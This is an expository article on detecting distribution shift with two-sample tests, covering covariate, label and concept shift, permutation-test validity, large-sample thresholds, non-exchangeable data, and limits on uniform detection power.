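# Detecting distribution shift in high-dimensional data with kernel and classifier two-sample tests, and the guarantees that hold for any distribution

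## The two-sample problem and the kinds of distribution shift

A two-sample test uses two collections of data to decide whether the same probability distribution produced both. Biologists use such tests to check whether two laboratories' measurements of the same tissue can go into one analysis. In machine learning, the tests are used to detect distribution shift, a difference between the distribution a model learned from and the one its later data follow. The usual assurances about a model's accuracy hold only while the two distributions match, and the model usually gives no sign when they stop matching. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) observed in *Failing Loudly* that learned systems tend to fail silently where ordinary software would raise an error.

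An image classifier might sort small colour photographs into ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Its developers hold out some photographs for validation, and n of these form the reference sample, with distribution P. After deployment, a batch of m new, unlabelled photographs arrives. This is the query sample, and its distribution Q is unknown. The two-sample problem is to decide from these samples whether P and Q differ. Gretton (2023) posed it in lecture slides using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of such photographs, and CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set made to resemble it.

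The reference sample comes from validation data because the network has been fitted to its training photographs, and its outputs on them may differ from its outputs on fresh ones even if P = Q. With training photographs as the reference, a test that used those outputs could raise a false alarm.

### The vocabulary of testing

The null hypothesis is that P = Q, and each of the infinitely many pairs with P ≠ Q is an alternative. A test computes one number from the two samples, the test statistic, which tends to grow as the samples become less alike. The test rejects the null hypothesis when the statistic passes a threshold. Rejecting when P = Q is a false alarm (a Type I error), and failing to reject when P ≠ Q is a miss (a Type II error).

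The level, α, is the upper limit on the probability of a false alarm. The user chooses it in advance, often as 0.05, and this choice determines the threshold. Power is the probability of rejecting P = Q for a given P and Q that differ. It depends on both the test and the alternative, so the same test may have power close to 1 against upside-down photographs but barely above α against slightly blurred ones.

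The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a statistic at least as extreme as the one observed. Rejecting whenever the p-value is at most α gives a test of level α. Ginsberg (2023), in *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models*, illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses. A fair coin gives at least 60 heads with probability about 0.028, so a one-sided test for bias towards heads rejects the null hypothesis of fairness at the 5% level. A two-sided test allots 2.5% to each direction, which raises the threshold for rejection to 61 heads. Ginsberg computes that this stricter test has a power of about 0.46 against a coin whose true rate of heads is 60%, so it misses the bias more than half the time. For the same reason, a two-sample test that does not reject is poor evidence that P = Q.

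A test is consistent if it maintains its level and its power against any fixed alternative tends to 1 as the samples grow. This property is asymptotic, so it doesn't specify how large the samples must be for the power to be useful.

### Why one-dimensional tests do not carry over

For single numbers the problem is old and well solved. Reduce each photograph to its mean brightness, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test applies. For every value z it compares the fraction of each sample at or below z, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two fractions:

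sup over z of |F_P(z) − F_Q(z)|,

where F_P and F_Q are the fractions in the reference and query samples. When P = Q and brightness varies continuously, only the order of the pooled values affects this gap. Its distribution is therefore the same whatever P is, and one table of thresholds for given sample sizes serves every continuous distribution.

*A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample Problem* (2008) points out that the construction needs a total order, in which one of any two different values comes first. Photographs have no such order. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, and each could be counted from the bottom of its range or from the top. *Kolmogorov-Smirnov GAN* (2024) puts the number of ways to define a cumulative distribution function in d dimensions at 2^d − 1, which is three for d = 2 and has more than 900 digits for the photograph. Dividing the space into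 cells and comparing how many points fall in each does no better, because halving the range of every coordinate already gives 2^3072 cells, nearly all of them empty.

One can still test each coordinate separately. As a simple baseline, Rabanser and colleagues run a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each of K coordinates and reject if the smallest p-value falls below α/K (the Bonferroni correction). On raw pixels with α = 0.05, this threshold is about 0.000016. A worse problem is that separate tests miss any change in how the coordinates depend on each other. Suppose two pixels always match under P and always differ under Q. If each is black half the time under both, neither pixel shows any change on its own.

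*Integral Probability Metrics Meet Neural Networks* (2023) extends the Kolmogorov–Smirnov idea by searching all directions in the space for the one along which the samples differ most. The search is a nonconvex optimisation problem, and there is no proof that practical algorithms such as gradient descent find the best direction. Text is even harder to handle, because sentences have no coordinates until someone chooses a numerical representation. The kernel statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) requires only a measure of similarity between two objects, so the data don't need an order.

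### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

A labelled photograph consists of an input x and a label y. These pairs have joint distribution p(x, y) in the reference data and q(x, y) in the new data. P and Q are the marginal distributions of the inputs, p(x) and q(x). Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found that researchers were using several names for the same concept and applying the same name to different concepts. They proposed "dataset shift" for any difference between the joint distributions, and classified the cases by which factor of the joint distribution changes.

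| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Can a test on unlabelled inputs detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x) | p(y given x) | Yes, with enough data |
| Label shift | p(y) | p(x given y) | Yes, under mild conditions |
| Concept shift, where inputs determine labels | p(y given x) | p(x) | No |
| Concept shift, where labels determine inputs | p(x given y) | p(y) | Only if p(x) changes as a result |

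In covariate shift, the plainest case, the inputs change but the rule for labelling them does not. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines it under the name "individual selection bias" and gives the example of a classifier that learns from photographs of chairs and bikes and then has to recognise them in paintings. A painted chair looks different from a photographed one, but its correct label is still "chair".

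Label shift is subtler because the distribution of labels, p(y), changes, and the new data have no labels. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a pneumonia predictor that flags about 0.1% of chest X-rays for several months and then 5% in January. One would suspect an outbreak, in which pneumonia has become more common but looks the same on an X-ray. A short argument from Lipton and colleagues shows that changes in p(y) can sometimes be detected from inputs alone, so Ginsberg's claim that they are undetectable in that setting is too strong.

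Let ŷ be the class that the classifier predicts. Under label shift, photographs of a given class look as they always did, so the classifier makes the same mistakes on them at the same rates. The proportions of predicted classes in the new data are therefore

q(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ given y) q(y) = Σ_y p(ŷ, y) w(y), with w(y) = q(y)/p(y).

The numbers p(ŷ, y) form the classifier's confusion matrix C, which records how often each prediction occurs with each true class. The predicted proportions are C times a vector of ones before the shift, and C times w after it. If C is invertible and the new data contain no class absent from the old, these products are equal only when every w(y) equals 1, so the predicted proportions change exactly when the true ones do. Since the predictions are functions of the photographs, a change in the distribution of predictions implies P ≠ Q.

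The classifier doesn't have to be very accurate for this to work. Suppose it labels 80% of cat photographs and 2% of all other photographs as "cat". If cats make up 10% of the data, it labels 9.8% of the photographs as "cat"; if their share rises to 30%, it labels 25.4% as "cat". Both figures are wrong, but the increase is clear. The labelled share would stay the same only if the classifier labelled cats and non-cats as "cat" at the same rate, in which case its confusion matrix would not be invertible.

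Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and labels. Moreno-Torres and colleagues define it differently depending on whether the inputs cause the label or the label causes the inputs. In detecting card fraud, a customer's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, so concept shift means that p(y given x) changes while the distribution of the inputs stays the same. In medicine, the disease causes the symptoms, so concept shift means that p(x given y) changes. For example, a disease may start to present with new symptoms, which will usually change the distribution of the inputs as well.

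Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes concept shift as a change in the definitions of the labels. Suppose the operator of the image classifier decides that vans, which used to count as cars, now count as trucks. The distribution of photographs stays the same, but the model is now wrong about every van it used to classify correctly. Because both samples of photographs come from the same distribution, a two-sample test on them raises an alarm with probability at most α, however many photographs the batch holds. Using a different statistic doesn't help, and neither does testing the network's predictions or internal features, because these also depend only on the photographs. Detecting the shift requires labeling some of the new data.

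Rejecting P = Q does not reveal which kind of shift occurred. Dive into Deep Learning notes that when the input fully determines the label, label shift can also satisfy the definition of covariate shift. In other cases, the difference matters. Lipton and colleagues consider diagnosing pneumonia from one feature, a cough. During an epidemic, the probability of pneumonia given a cough may rise sharply, but a correction that assumed covariate shift would hold that probability fixed.

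### Shifted batches, abnormal inputs and rising error

Two-sample tests assess whether a batch of data has shifted. They do not determine whether a single input, such as one photograph, is abnormal, which is the task of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. They also do not show whether a shift is harmful, meaning that it raises the model's error.

The two questions can easily have different answers. Every photograph in the batch with 30% cats may be ordinary, since only the proportions have shifted. P also produces a strange photograph now and then, so finding one in a large batch is little evidence that Q differs from P. Rabanser and colleagues state that their batch tests cannot decide whether a given sample is in or out of distribution.

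A shift does not always harm a model's accuracy. Ginsberg blacks out the corners of images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a simple neural network stays close to 100% accuracy, presumably because the digits sit in the middle. In his heart-disease data, the shift is harder to see but does harm. The reference patients come from databases in Cleveland and Hungary and the new ones from Switzerland and Long Beach, and the distributions of the nine variables look similar when plotted one at a time. Yet a small neural network's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, falls from 0.85 to 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Ginsberg treats this as covariate shift, but the fall below chance suggests that the relation between the measurements and the disease also differed between the hospitals, which no comparison of inputs could have detected.

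### Three meanings of "distribution-independent"

Some guarantees for shift detection depend on how far apart P and Q are, so they need a measure of distance. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event, or equivalently half the L1 distance between their densities:

TV(P, Q) = sup over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx.

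Total variation distance (TV) runs from 0, when P = Q, to 1, when the two never produce the same data. If the share of cats rises from 10% to 30% and the other classes shrink in proportion, the distance is 0.2 when the class of every photograph is unmistakable, and smaller when classes overlap. The distance also determines how well anyone could guess whether a photograph came from P or Q. If both are equally likely, the best possible guess is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, which is 60% here, so a series of such guesses is equivalent to tosses of Ginsberg's biased coin. Total variation does not measure how harmful a shift is. If one pixel in every new photograph is set to a value that it almost never takes in the reference data, the distance is close to 1, though few classifiers would perform any differently.

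Researchers call a method "distribution-independent" or "distribution-free" on the strength of quite different guarantees.

A test has a **false-alarm guarantee** if, for every P, it rejects with probability at most α when Q = P. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) gives a test that achieves this with a threshold that depends only on the sample size, α and an upper bound on the kernel's values. Permutation tests, which recompute the statistic after shuffling the two samples together, also achieve it. An older multivariate test by Friedman and Rafsky counts links between the two samples in a tree joining neighbouring points. It lacks the guarantee because it relies on a large-sample approximation, and its exact threshold at a finite sample size depends on P. The guarantee alone is easy to satisfy, since a procedure that ignored the data and rejected at random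 5% of the time would satisfy it at α = 0.05.

A test has a **detection guarantee** if it rejects with high probability whenever P and Q are at least ε apart in a stated distance, at a sample size that depends on ε but not on the pair. Whether a test can have this guarantee depends on the distance chosen. For MMD with a bounded kernel, Gretton and colleagues bound the probability that the sample estimate strays far from the true value, and the bound is the same for all P and Q. The test therefore rejects with high probability when the true MMD is large enough.

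The terminology does not distinguish these two guarantees. The 2008 preprint of the kernel test describes its bounds as "distribution-independent", while the 2012 paper describes its tests as "distribution-free", meaning that the test threshold does not depend on the distribution of the data. This body of work provides both guarantees, but readers who see either term in another paper have to check which guarantee it proves.

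An **error guarantee** holds for every Q and concerns the model's mistakes rather than any alarm. One example is PQ learning, which Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in 2020 and Ginsberg builds on. It produces classifiers that may decline to answer on some inputs, with performance guarantees under arbitrary covariate shift. "Every Q" here means every distribution of inputs under an unchanged labelling rule. The guarantee no longer applies if the vans move to another class, because that changes the labelling rule.

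## Controlling false alarms for every distribution

A false-alarm guarantee is hard to give because it requires a threshold that works for every P. When nothing has changed, the values of a statistic such as MMD still depend on P, which is unknown for data such as photographs in 3,072 dimensions. Concentration inequalities give thresholds that hold for every P, but they usually greatly reduce the test's power. A permutation test instead computes its threshold from the two samples.

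### The permutation test step by step

Take n reference photographs, m query photographs and any statistic T that tends to grow as the samples become less alike.

1. Compute T₀, the value of T on the two samples as they arrived.
2. Pool the n + m photographs and shuffle them, so that every order is equally likely.
3. Treat the first n as the reference sample and the other m as the query sample, and compute T again.
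4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh shuffles to get B shuffled values, T₁ to T_B.
5. Compute p = (1 + the number of shuffled values at least as large as T₀)/(B + 1), and reject P = Q if p ≤ α.

If B = 999 and 12 of the shuffled values reach T₀, then p = 13/1000, and the test rejects at the 5% level.

The added 1s count the original arrangement among the possible ones. Suppose α = 0.01 and B = 19. When P = Q, T₀ exceeds all 19 shuffled values about one time in twenty. Without the 1s, the p-value in those cases would be 0, and the test would raise false alarms at five times the rate the user chose.

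The guarantee holds for every B, but a small B has drawbacks. With fewer than 19 shuffles, the p-value is always above 0.05. The p-value also varies more from one random set of shuffles to the next. If all possible shuffles would give a p-value of 0.05, the standard deviation is about 0.015 with B = 199 and 0.007 with B = 999.

### Why the false-alarm rate cannot exceed α

If P = Q and the photographs are independent, the pool consists of n + m independent draws from one distribution. It is therefore exchangeable, meaning that reordering it leaves its joint distribution unchanged.

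Suppose we know which photographs are in the pool but not the order in which they arrived. By exchangeability, the original order is equally likely to be any of the possible orders. The same is true of each shuffled order, and a uniform shuffle is independent of the original order. The original order and the B shuffled ones are therefore B + 1 independent draws from the same uniform distribution over orders, so T₀ is as likely as any of the other values to have any given rank among them.

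Let k be α(B + 1) rounded down. Call a value extreme if at most k of the B + 1 values, itself included, are at least as large as it is. The test rejects when T₀ is extreme. There are never more than k extreme values, because all of them are at least as large as the smallest extreme value. So T₀ is extreme with probability at most k/(B + 1), which is at most α. This bound holds for every possible pool, so it also holds on average over pools.

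*The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias* (2026) gives a short version of this proof for a test that goes through every split, and *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection and Inference for High-Dimensional Distributions* (2026) proves the case of random shuffles. Neither proof depends on the form of P, the number of dimensions or the sample size. The statistic can be anything, even badly biased, as long as the user fixes it in advance. For example, the estimated Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points of one sample must move to match the other, is above zero for finite samples even when P = Q. The shuffled values have the same upward bias, so the comparison remains fair.

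Ties push the false-alarm rate below α. *Locally Differentially Private Two-Sample Testing* (2025) notes that a suitable random rule can restore the exact level. The guarantee covers one test on one batch, so a user who repeats the test every day will accumulate false alarms. The same ranking argument gives conformal p-values for single inputs.

### Very small samples and restricted shuffles

There are 20 ways to split six photographs into a reference sample and a query sample of three each. Suppose the reference photographs have mean brightness 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the query photographs have 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and T is the absolute difference between the two sample means. The original split gives the largest value of T, but swapping the two samples gives the same value, so p = 2/20 = 0.10. A test at the 5% level therefore cannot reject the null hypothesis, even though every query photograph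 is brighter than every reference photograph.

MMD has the same limitation when the samples are of equal size, because swapping the two samples leaves it unchanged, so every split ties with its swapped version. With four photographs in each sample, there are 70 splits and the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.029. With three in one sample and four in the other, the minimum is the same with one fewer photograph, because there are only 35 splits and swapping the samples never produces another of them. At the sample sizes usual in machine learning, there are so many splits that only B limits how small the p-value can be.

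A permutation test that uses only some of the shuffles, for example those that take exactly half of each new sample from the old reference sample, can raise false alarms more often than its level α allows. Ramdas, Barber and colleagues (2022) give an example with four numbers in *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions*. The statistic is the sum of the first two numbers, and the permitted arrangements are the original and two others, each of which moves the last two numbers to the front. Both shuffles therefore compare the original sum with the sum of the last two numbers. The original sum is larger half the time, which gives p = 1/3, so a test at α = 1/3 has a false-alarm rate of 50%.

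To control false alarms, permutation tests usually require the permitted shuffles to form a group, meaning that applying one after another always gives a permitted shuffle. Ramdas and colleagues prove that an arbitrary set also works if the user hides which arrangement was the original by drawing one extra shuffle from the set at random and applying its inverse before each of the others.

### Statistics learned from the data

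In the proof, T is a fixed rule that turns an arrangement of the photographs into a number. The rule may include training a model, but then the training must be repeated for every shuffle.

Suppose the user trains a linear classifier to tell fifty reference photographs from fifty query photographs, and T is its accuracy on those same hundred photographs. In 3,072 dimensions, a linear classifier can, barring coincidences, separate any fifty of them from the other fifty. If the user trains it only once, on the original samples, its accuracy is 100% on the original split and about 50% on shuffled ones. The p-value is then 1/(B + 1), so the test raises an alarm practically every time, even if P = Q. If the user retrains the classifier after each shuffle, every accuracy is 100% and p = 1, so the test is valid but never detects a shift.

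Holding out data gives a test that is both valid and useful. The user trains the classifier on half of each sample and runs the permutation test only on the other half. The classifier is a fixed rule for the held-out photographs, and it will separate them only if it has learned a real difference. The reference sample must come from validation photographs for the same reason.

Splitting the data leaves fewer samples for training and for testing, while retraining takes more computation. Wang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Calibration and Power Benchmarks in Two-Sample Random-Integration Tests*, studies tests that learn a direction along which two groups differ, and guarantees the level by refitting the direction on every reference data set. This took about 1.2 seconds for 999 data sets in 300 dimensions, with thirteen candidate statistics. Training a neural network 999 times would take much longer.

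Choosing the best of several statistics is also a form of learning. Wang repeats this choice on every reference data set and compares the best result on the real data with the best results on the reference sets. The false-alarm rates of these combined tests stayed between 4.89% and 5.39%. Compared with using one fixed statistic, choosing among seven raised power from 16% to 64% against a difference that the fixed statistic mostly missed, but lowered it from 74% to 63% against one that suited the fixed statistic.

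Calculations that ignore which sample a point belongs to do not need to be repeated after each shuffle. For example, a kernel's width can be set once to the median distance between points in the pool, because shuffling does not change that distance. Reusing calculations that depend on the original order is less safe. *DOMIC* (2026), which applies permutation tests to weather records among other data, computes its features once and ranks tied values in time order. Its exactness proof does not cover this way of breaking ties, so the analysis also includes a version that breaks them at random.

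### Thresholds from large-sample theory

The older approach avoids shuffling by deriving the distribution that the statistic approaches as the samples grow and taking the threshold from that limit. Gao and Shao (2021), in *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, state that an MMD permutation test with B shuffles in d dimensions takes on the order of (n + m)²dB operations, compared with (n + m)²d when a formula gives the threshold. For a fixed kernel, the gap is smaller in practice if the program stores the kernel values, because each shuffle then only adds up stored numbers.

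For MMD in a fixed number of dimensions, the limit under P = Q is an infinite weighted sum of squared normal variables, and the weights depend on the unknown P. Kim and Ramdas (2020), in *Dimension-agnostic inference using cross U-statistics*, explain what happens to such limits as the dimension grows, using the simpler problem of testing whether one distribution has mean zero. Let U be the average inner product between different data points. If the d coordinates are uncorrelated with variances σ₁², …, σ_d², then for large n and fixed d

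nU ≈ σ₁²(ξ₁² − 1) + … + σ_d²(ξ_d² − 1),

where the ξ's are independent standard normal variables. With one coordinate the distribution is strongly skewed. With thousands of coordinates of similar variance, the central limit theorem makes it nearly normal. If one variance dwarfs the rest, it stays skewed however large d becomes.

A threshold taken from the wrong limit gives the wrong false alarm rate. In the one-coordinate case, a normal threshold meant to give 5% false alarms gives 6.8%, and one meant to give 1% gives 3.8%. Using the skewed limit when the normal one applies reduces a nominal 5% to about 2.2%, which also reduces power. Estimating the weights doesn't solve the problem when d is large compared with n, because a few hundred photographs are too few to estimate the variances and correlations of 3,072 pixels well. The number of pixels doesn't determine which limit applies either,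 because neighbouring pixels are so strongly correlated that the data may vary in far fewer directions. Kim and Ramdas ask whether someone with 100 points in 20 dimensions should assume that n is much larger than d or that d/n stays near 0.2 as both grow, which is impossible to tell from a single data set.

Gao and Shao's remedy is to studentise MMD, dividing it by an estimate of its standard deviation computed from the pooled sample. They prove that the result approaches a standard normal distribution when the sample size and the dimension both grow, at any relative rates, under conditions that limit the dependence between coordinates. Their bound on the error is of order (1/N + r/d)^(1/5), where N = n + m and coordinates more than r places apart are independent. The bound shrinks so slowly that the simulations are a better guide to the accuracy of the approximation. In the simulations,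 adding dimensions improved the approximation noticeably, but adding data at a fixed dimension hardly improved it.

Kim and Ramdas split the data instead. They use one half to estimate the function, or direction, that best reveals a difference. They then apply that function to each point in the other half, which gives one number per point. The test statistic is the average of these numbers divided by its standard error. Since the numbers are one-dimensional, an ordinary central limit theorem applies whatever the original dimension. For the mean test, the error in the normal approximation is at most of order 1/√m₁, where m₁ is the number of points in the second half, provided the tails are not too heavy in any direction. Kim and Ramdas call such a test dimension-agnostic. They point out that permutation tests already have this property, and offer their method for problems where permutation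 is impossible or takes too long.

Splitting the data reduces efficiency by a factor of √2, so the split test needs about 41% more data for the same power. Wang simulated a two-sample version with 40 points per group in 300 dimensions. When the difference was spread thinly over many coordinates, an unsplit test of the same kind had a power of 74%, and the split test had 47% or 52%, depending on its threshold. The factor of √2 alone would give about 49%.

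The following table gives the rates at which tests with a nominal level of 5% rejected a true null hypothesis.

| Source of the threshold | Setting | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling, MMD | Gao and Shao: 25 points against 25, 50 or 100 dimensions | 3.8–6.3% |
| Normal limit, studentised MMD | The same | 5.5–7.1% |
| Simulated data with refitting, four mean tests | Wang: 40 against 40, 60 dimensions | 4.7–5.1% |
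| Published large-sample limits, two mean tests | The same | 6.0–9.9% |
| Normal limit, split mean test | Wang: 40 against 40, 300 dimensions | 6.1% |
| Student's t distribution, split mean test | The same | 4.9% |

The spread in the first row is about what chance would produce, since each figure comes from 1,000 simulated data sets and has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The studentised figures come from 5,000 data sets each, and all are slightly above 5%. In Wang's comparison, one of the published limits gives a false alarm rate nearly twice the nominal rate.

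Wang's good results with simulated data rely on assumptions that shuffling doesn't need. Wang tests the null hypothesis that two Gaussian groups have equal means, using reference data from a Gaussian model with uncorrelated coordinates. When neighbouring coordinates had a correlation of 0.7, one such test rejected a true null hypothesis 8.88% of the time. When the pooled data are exchangeable and the computation is feasible, there is little reason to prefer either kind of approximation to shuffling.

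### When the pooled data are not exchangeable

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents the permutation test as a test of exchangeability. P = Q implies exchangeability only if the data points are also independent, or if any dependence among them is unaffected by their order. Otherwise the test can reject far too often when the distribution hasn't changed.

Time series are the most common case. Suppose a camera records the brightness of a scene every second. Successive readings have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation decays geometrically as the gap between readings grows. The reference and query samples are two long stretches of these readings. The mean of each stretch then has 19 times the variance it would have if the readings were independent. Shuffling breaks up the slow drifts, so the differences in means between shuffled samples are much too small, and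 a test of the difference in means at the 5% level falsely rejects about 65% of the time. Longer stretches don't lower this rate. Keeping only one reading in fifty nearly removes the correlation, but the guarantee is then only approximate.

A user can run a permutation test whose statistic measures serial correlation, and a rejection is good evidence against exchangeability. But *DOMIC* proves that no procedure can certify exchangeability from a single series. Any observed sequence could have come from a process that always produces exactly that sequence, which is not exchangeable unless all the values are equal.

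Near-duplicates cause a similar problem. Suppose the 200 query photographs consist of ten nearly identical frames from each of 20 scenes, while the 200 reference photographs all show different scenes. Each query photograph follows P on its own, but the batch contains only about 20 independent observations, so a 5% test of mean brightness will reject about 40% of the time. Keeping one frame per scene solves the problem. If each scene instead appears once in each sample, the samples resemble each other more than shuffled ones do, and the test loses power.

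When data come from several hospitals, part of the difficulty is deciding which differences the test should detect. Suppose the reference X-rays come from fifty hospitals and the query batch from one. Hospitals have different scanners and patients, so the distribution at one hospital differs from the mixture of fifty. Given enough X-rays, the test will reject even if no hospital has changed anything. The rejection is correct, since P ≠ Q, but it results from drawing the batch from a single hospital, not from the kind of shift the operator wanted to detect.

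If the query hospital is one of the fifty, its own earlier X-rays make a better reference sample. If both samples cover several hospitals, the user can restrict the shuffling to X-rays from the same hospital. *Doubly Robust Kernel Statistics for Testing Distributional Treatment Effects* (2022) proves that shuffling within groups gives a valid p-value if the data in each group are exchangeable under the null hypothesis.

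The user can still test whether a hospital outside the fifty is unusual among hospitals by shuffling whole hospitals. The user takes the same number of X-rays from each of the 51 hospitals, measures how far each hospital's X-rays lie from those of the other fifty, and ranks the new hospital by this distance. The smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02, and taking more X-rays from the new hospital would not lower it.

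## Why no test can promise to detect every shift

A permutation test limits false alarms for every distribution P, but it does not limit misses. No test can guarantee that it will detect a shift of a given size in total variation distance. Gretton and colleagues prove this by constructing, for any sample size, a distribution Q that is as far from P as possible in that distance but whose samples look like samples from P.

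### The replayed archive

Suppose P is continuous, so that two independent draws never coincide, and let Q pick uniformly at random from a fixed set of N points drawn from P. For the image classifier, this would happen if a fault replaced the live camera feed with random photographs from an archive of N old ones. (Digital photographs take finitely many values, but exact repeats are so rare that this hardly matters.) Q puts all its probability on the archived points and P gives them probability zero, so the total variation distance between P and Q is 1.

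Now take n draws from Q. If they come from n different places in the archive, they are simply n independent draws from P, made when the archive was filled. The test then receives the same kind of data as when Q = P, and it rejects with probability at most α. It can do better only if some photograph appears twice. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of draws, and each pair coincides with probability 1/N. Averaged over all the archives that P could produce, therefore,

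power ≤ α + n(n − 1)/(2N).

The test's power against at least one archive is no higher than this average. With n = 1,000 and N = 10^9, that power exceeds α by less than 0.0005. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the reference sample, so it holds even for someone who knows P exactly. For any n, a large enough archive brings the bound arbitrarily close to α.

Gretton and colleagues take N = n² and give the probability of no repeat as above 0.63. That is slightly too high, since the probability falls below 0.63 at n = 10 and tends to e^(−1/2), or about 0.607, as n grows. The argument still holds, but a test that rejects whenever a photograph appears twice detects an archive as small as n² photographs about 39% of the time and never raises a false alarm. For an archive of a billion photographs, this test needs about 37,000 draws to have an even chance of detecting it.

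A shift from P to the archive is as large as possible in total variation, but it would hardly affect a classifier trained beforehand. The classifier's error on a billion photographs drawn from P is almost exactly its error under P.

### Ripples in a smooth density

The archive might seem to work only because Q is a collection of isolated points, but smooth densities cause the same trouble. Let P be uniform on [0, 1], and let Q_j have density 1 + sin(2πjx) for a whole number j. This density ripples above and below 1, j times over. Its total variation distance from P is

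½ ∫ |sin(2πjx)| dx = 1/π ≈ 0.318,

whatever j is.

For any fixed test and sample size n, the power against Q_j is an integral over all possible query samples, in which the sample x₁, …, x_n has weight (1 + sin(2πjx₁)) × … × (1 + sin(2πjx_n)). Multiplying this out gives 1 plus terms that each contain at least one sine. The 1 contributes the rejection rate under P, which is at most α. As j grows, the sines oscillate faster and their positive and negative parts cancel, so the contributions of the other terms tend to zero (the Riemann–Lebesgue lemma). The power therefore tends to a limit of at most α, while the distance between P and Q_j stays at 0.318.

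It matters whether the test is chosen before or after j. Someone who knows j can average sin(2πjx) over the query sample, which gives about 0 under P and about ½ under Q_j, so a few dozen points are enough to tell the two apart. Even without knowing j, one can check many frequencies at once. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of bounded numbers strays from its expected value, 1,000 points are enough to check a trillion values of j with a false-alarm rate below 3%. A well-designed test therefore misses the ripples only at extreme frequencies. Differences with less regular shapes are much harder to find.

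### Consistency and uniform power

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is consistent against every Q_j, so its power tends to 1 for each as the samples grow. But the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution functions is only 1/(πj), while the 5% threshold for two samples of size n is about 1.36√(2/n). The gap reaches the threshold at about n = 36j², which is 36 points per sample for j = 1, about 3,600 for j = 10 and about 360,000 for j = 100. Because this number grows without limit as j increases, no single sample size is sufficient for every Q_j.

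Uniform power requires one sample size that works for every pair of distributions at least ε apart. The archive and ripple examples show that this is impossible when distance is measured in total variation, without further assumptions. The consistency theorems for kernel tests still hold because they concern one fixed pair at a time.

Papers on multivariate tests sometimes report that a test can detect differences of order 1/√n in any number of dimensions. These claims don't establish uniform power. Arias-Castro, Pelletier and Saligrama (2016), in *Remember the Curse of Dimensionality*, trace them to a restricted kind of alternative, in which Q has density p + εh and the shape h stays fixed while its size ε shrinks. In the ripple example, this means holding j fixed and lowering the height of the ripples. Arias-Castro and colleagues find such alternatives hard to motivate when both distributions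 are unknown. Fixed-shape alternatives are reasonable when the user knows what shift to look for, such as a camera's images gradually darkening. For an unknown shift, the relevant quantity is the test's power against the worst h.

### A finite number of outcomes

If the data can take only k values, uniform power in total variation is possible with no further assumptions. Chan, Diakonikolas, Valiant and Valiant (2014), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, established how much data it takes. For distributions at least ε apart in L1 distance, which is twice the total variation, the necessary and sufficient size of each sample is of order

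max(k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), k^(1/2)/ε²).

With k = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, both terms equal 10,000. With a million outcomes, the first term dominates and gives about 215,000, so a test can succeed without seeing most of the outcomes. Learning the distribution takes more data. For k = 10,000, an error of 0.1 requires about a million points, because the best possible estimate has a squared total variation error of order k/n (Gerber, Jiang and colleagues, 2023, *Density estimation using the perceptron*).

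One can always reduce photographs to a small number of outcomes, for instance by recording only which of ten classes the classifier predicts. With k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 300 predictions, ignoring constant factors. The guarantee then covers only shifts that change the proportions of predicted classes. The archive of a billion photographs would change those proportions by at most a few thousandths of a percentage point.

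### What smoothness buys

For continuous data, limiting how sharply the densities can vary has a similar effect. The slope of 1 + sin(2πjx) reaches 2πj, so a bound on the slope rules out all but the lowest frequencies. Higher-frequency ripples can satisfy the bound only if their amplitude is smaller.

Arias-Castro and colleagues work out the consequences for densities on the d-dimensional unit cube with Hölder smoothness s. For s = 1, this means that a constant L bounds both the density and its rate of change, and a larger s also restricts higher derivatives. They measure separation by the L2 distance, the square root of ∫(p − q)². With n points in each sample, the smallest separation that a test can reliably detect is of order

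n^(−2s/(4s+d)), so a separation of ε requires n of order ε^(−(2 + d/(2s))).

If the separation is below a certain constant times this rate, every test's worst-case probabilities of a false alarm and a miss add up to at least ½. According to Gerber and colleagues, the same exponent applies when the separation is measured in total variation.

The proof of the lower bound starts from the uniform density and divides the cube into K small cells. It adds a small bump in each cell and tosses a coin to decide whether to turn the bump upside down. This produces 2^K possible densities, all equally far from uniform. Because the direction of each bump is unknown, a single point in a cell carries no information. A test needs cells with two or more points, which are rare when K is large. Detection is therefore impossible until n reaches about √K/ε², which matches the second term in the formula for k outcomes.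 (The first term arises when a few very common outcomes hide differences among many rare ones, which bounded densities rule out.) Smoothness limits the height of a bump in a cell of width w to about w^s, so a separation of ε allows up to about ε^(−d/s) cells. Substituting this for K gives the rate.

A simple test achieves it by dividing each side of the cube into κ equal parts, with κ about n^(2/(4s+d)), counting the points of each sample in every cell, and adding up the squared differences between the counts. Arias-Castro and colleagues recommend taking the threshold from a permutation test in practice. With that threshold, the false-alarm guarantee holds for every P, and only the detection guarantee depends on smoothness.

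The following table gives the value of ε^(−(2 + d/(2s))) for ε = 0.1.

| Dimension | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 2 | 1,000 | 300 | 160 |
| d = 10 | 10^7 | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| d = 20 | 10^12 | 10^7 | 10,000 |

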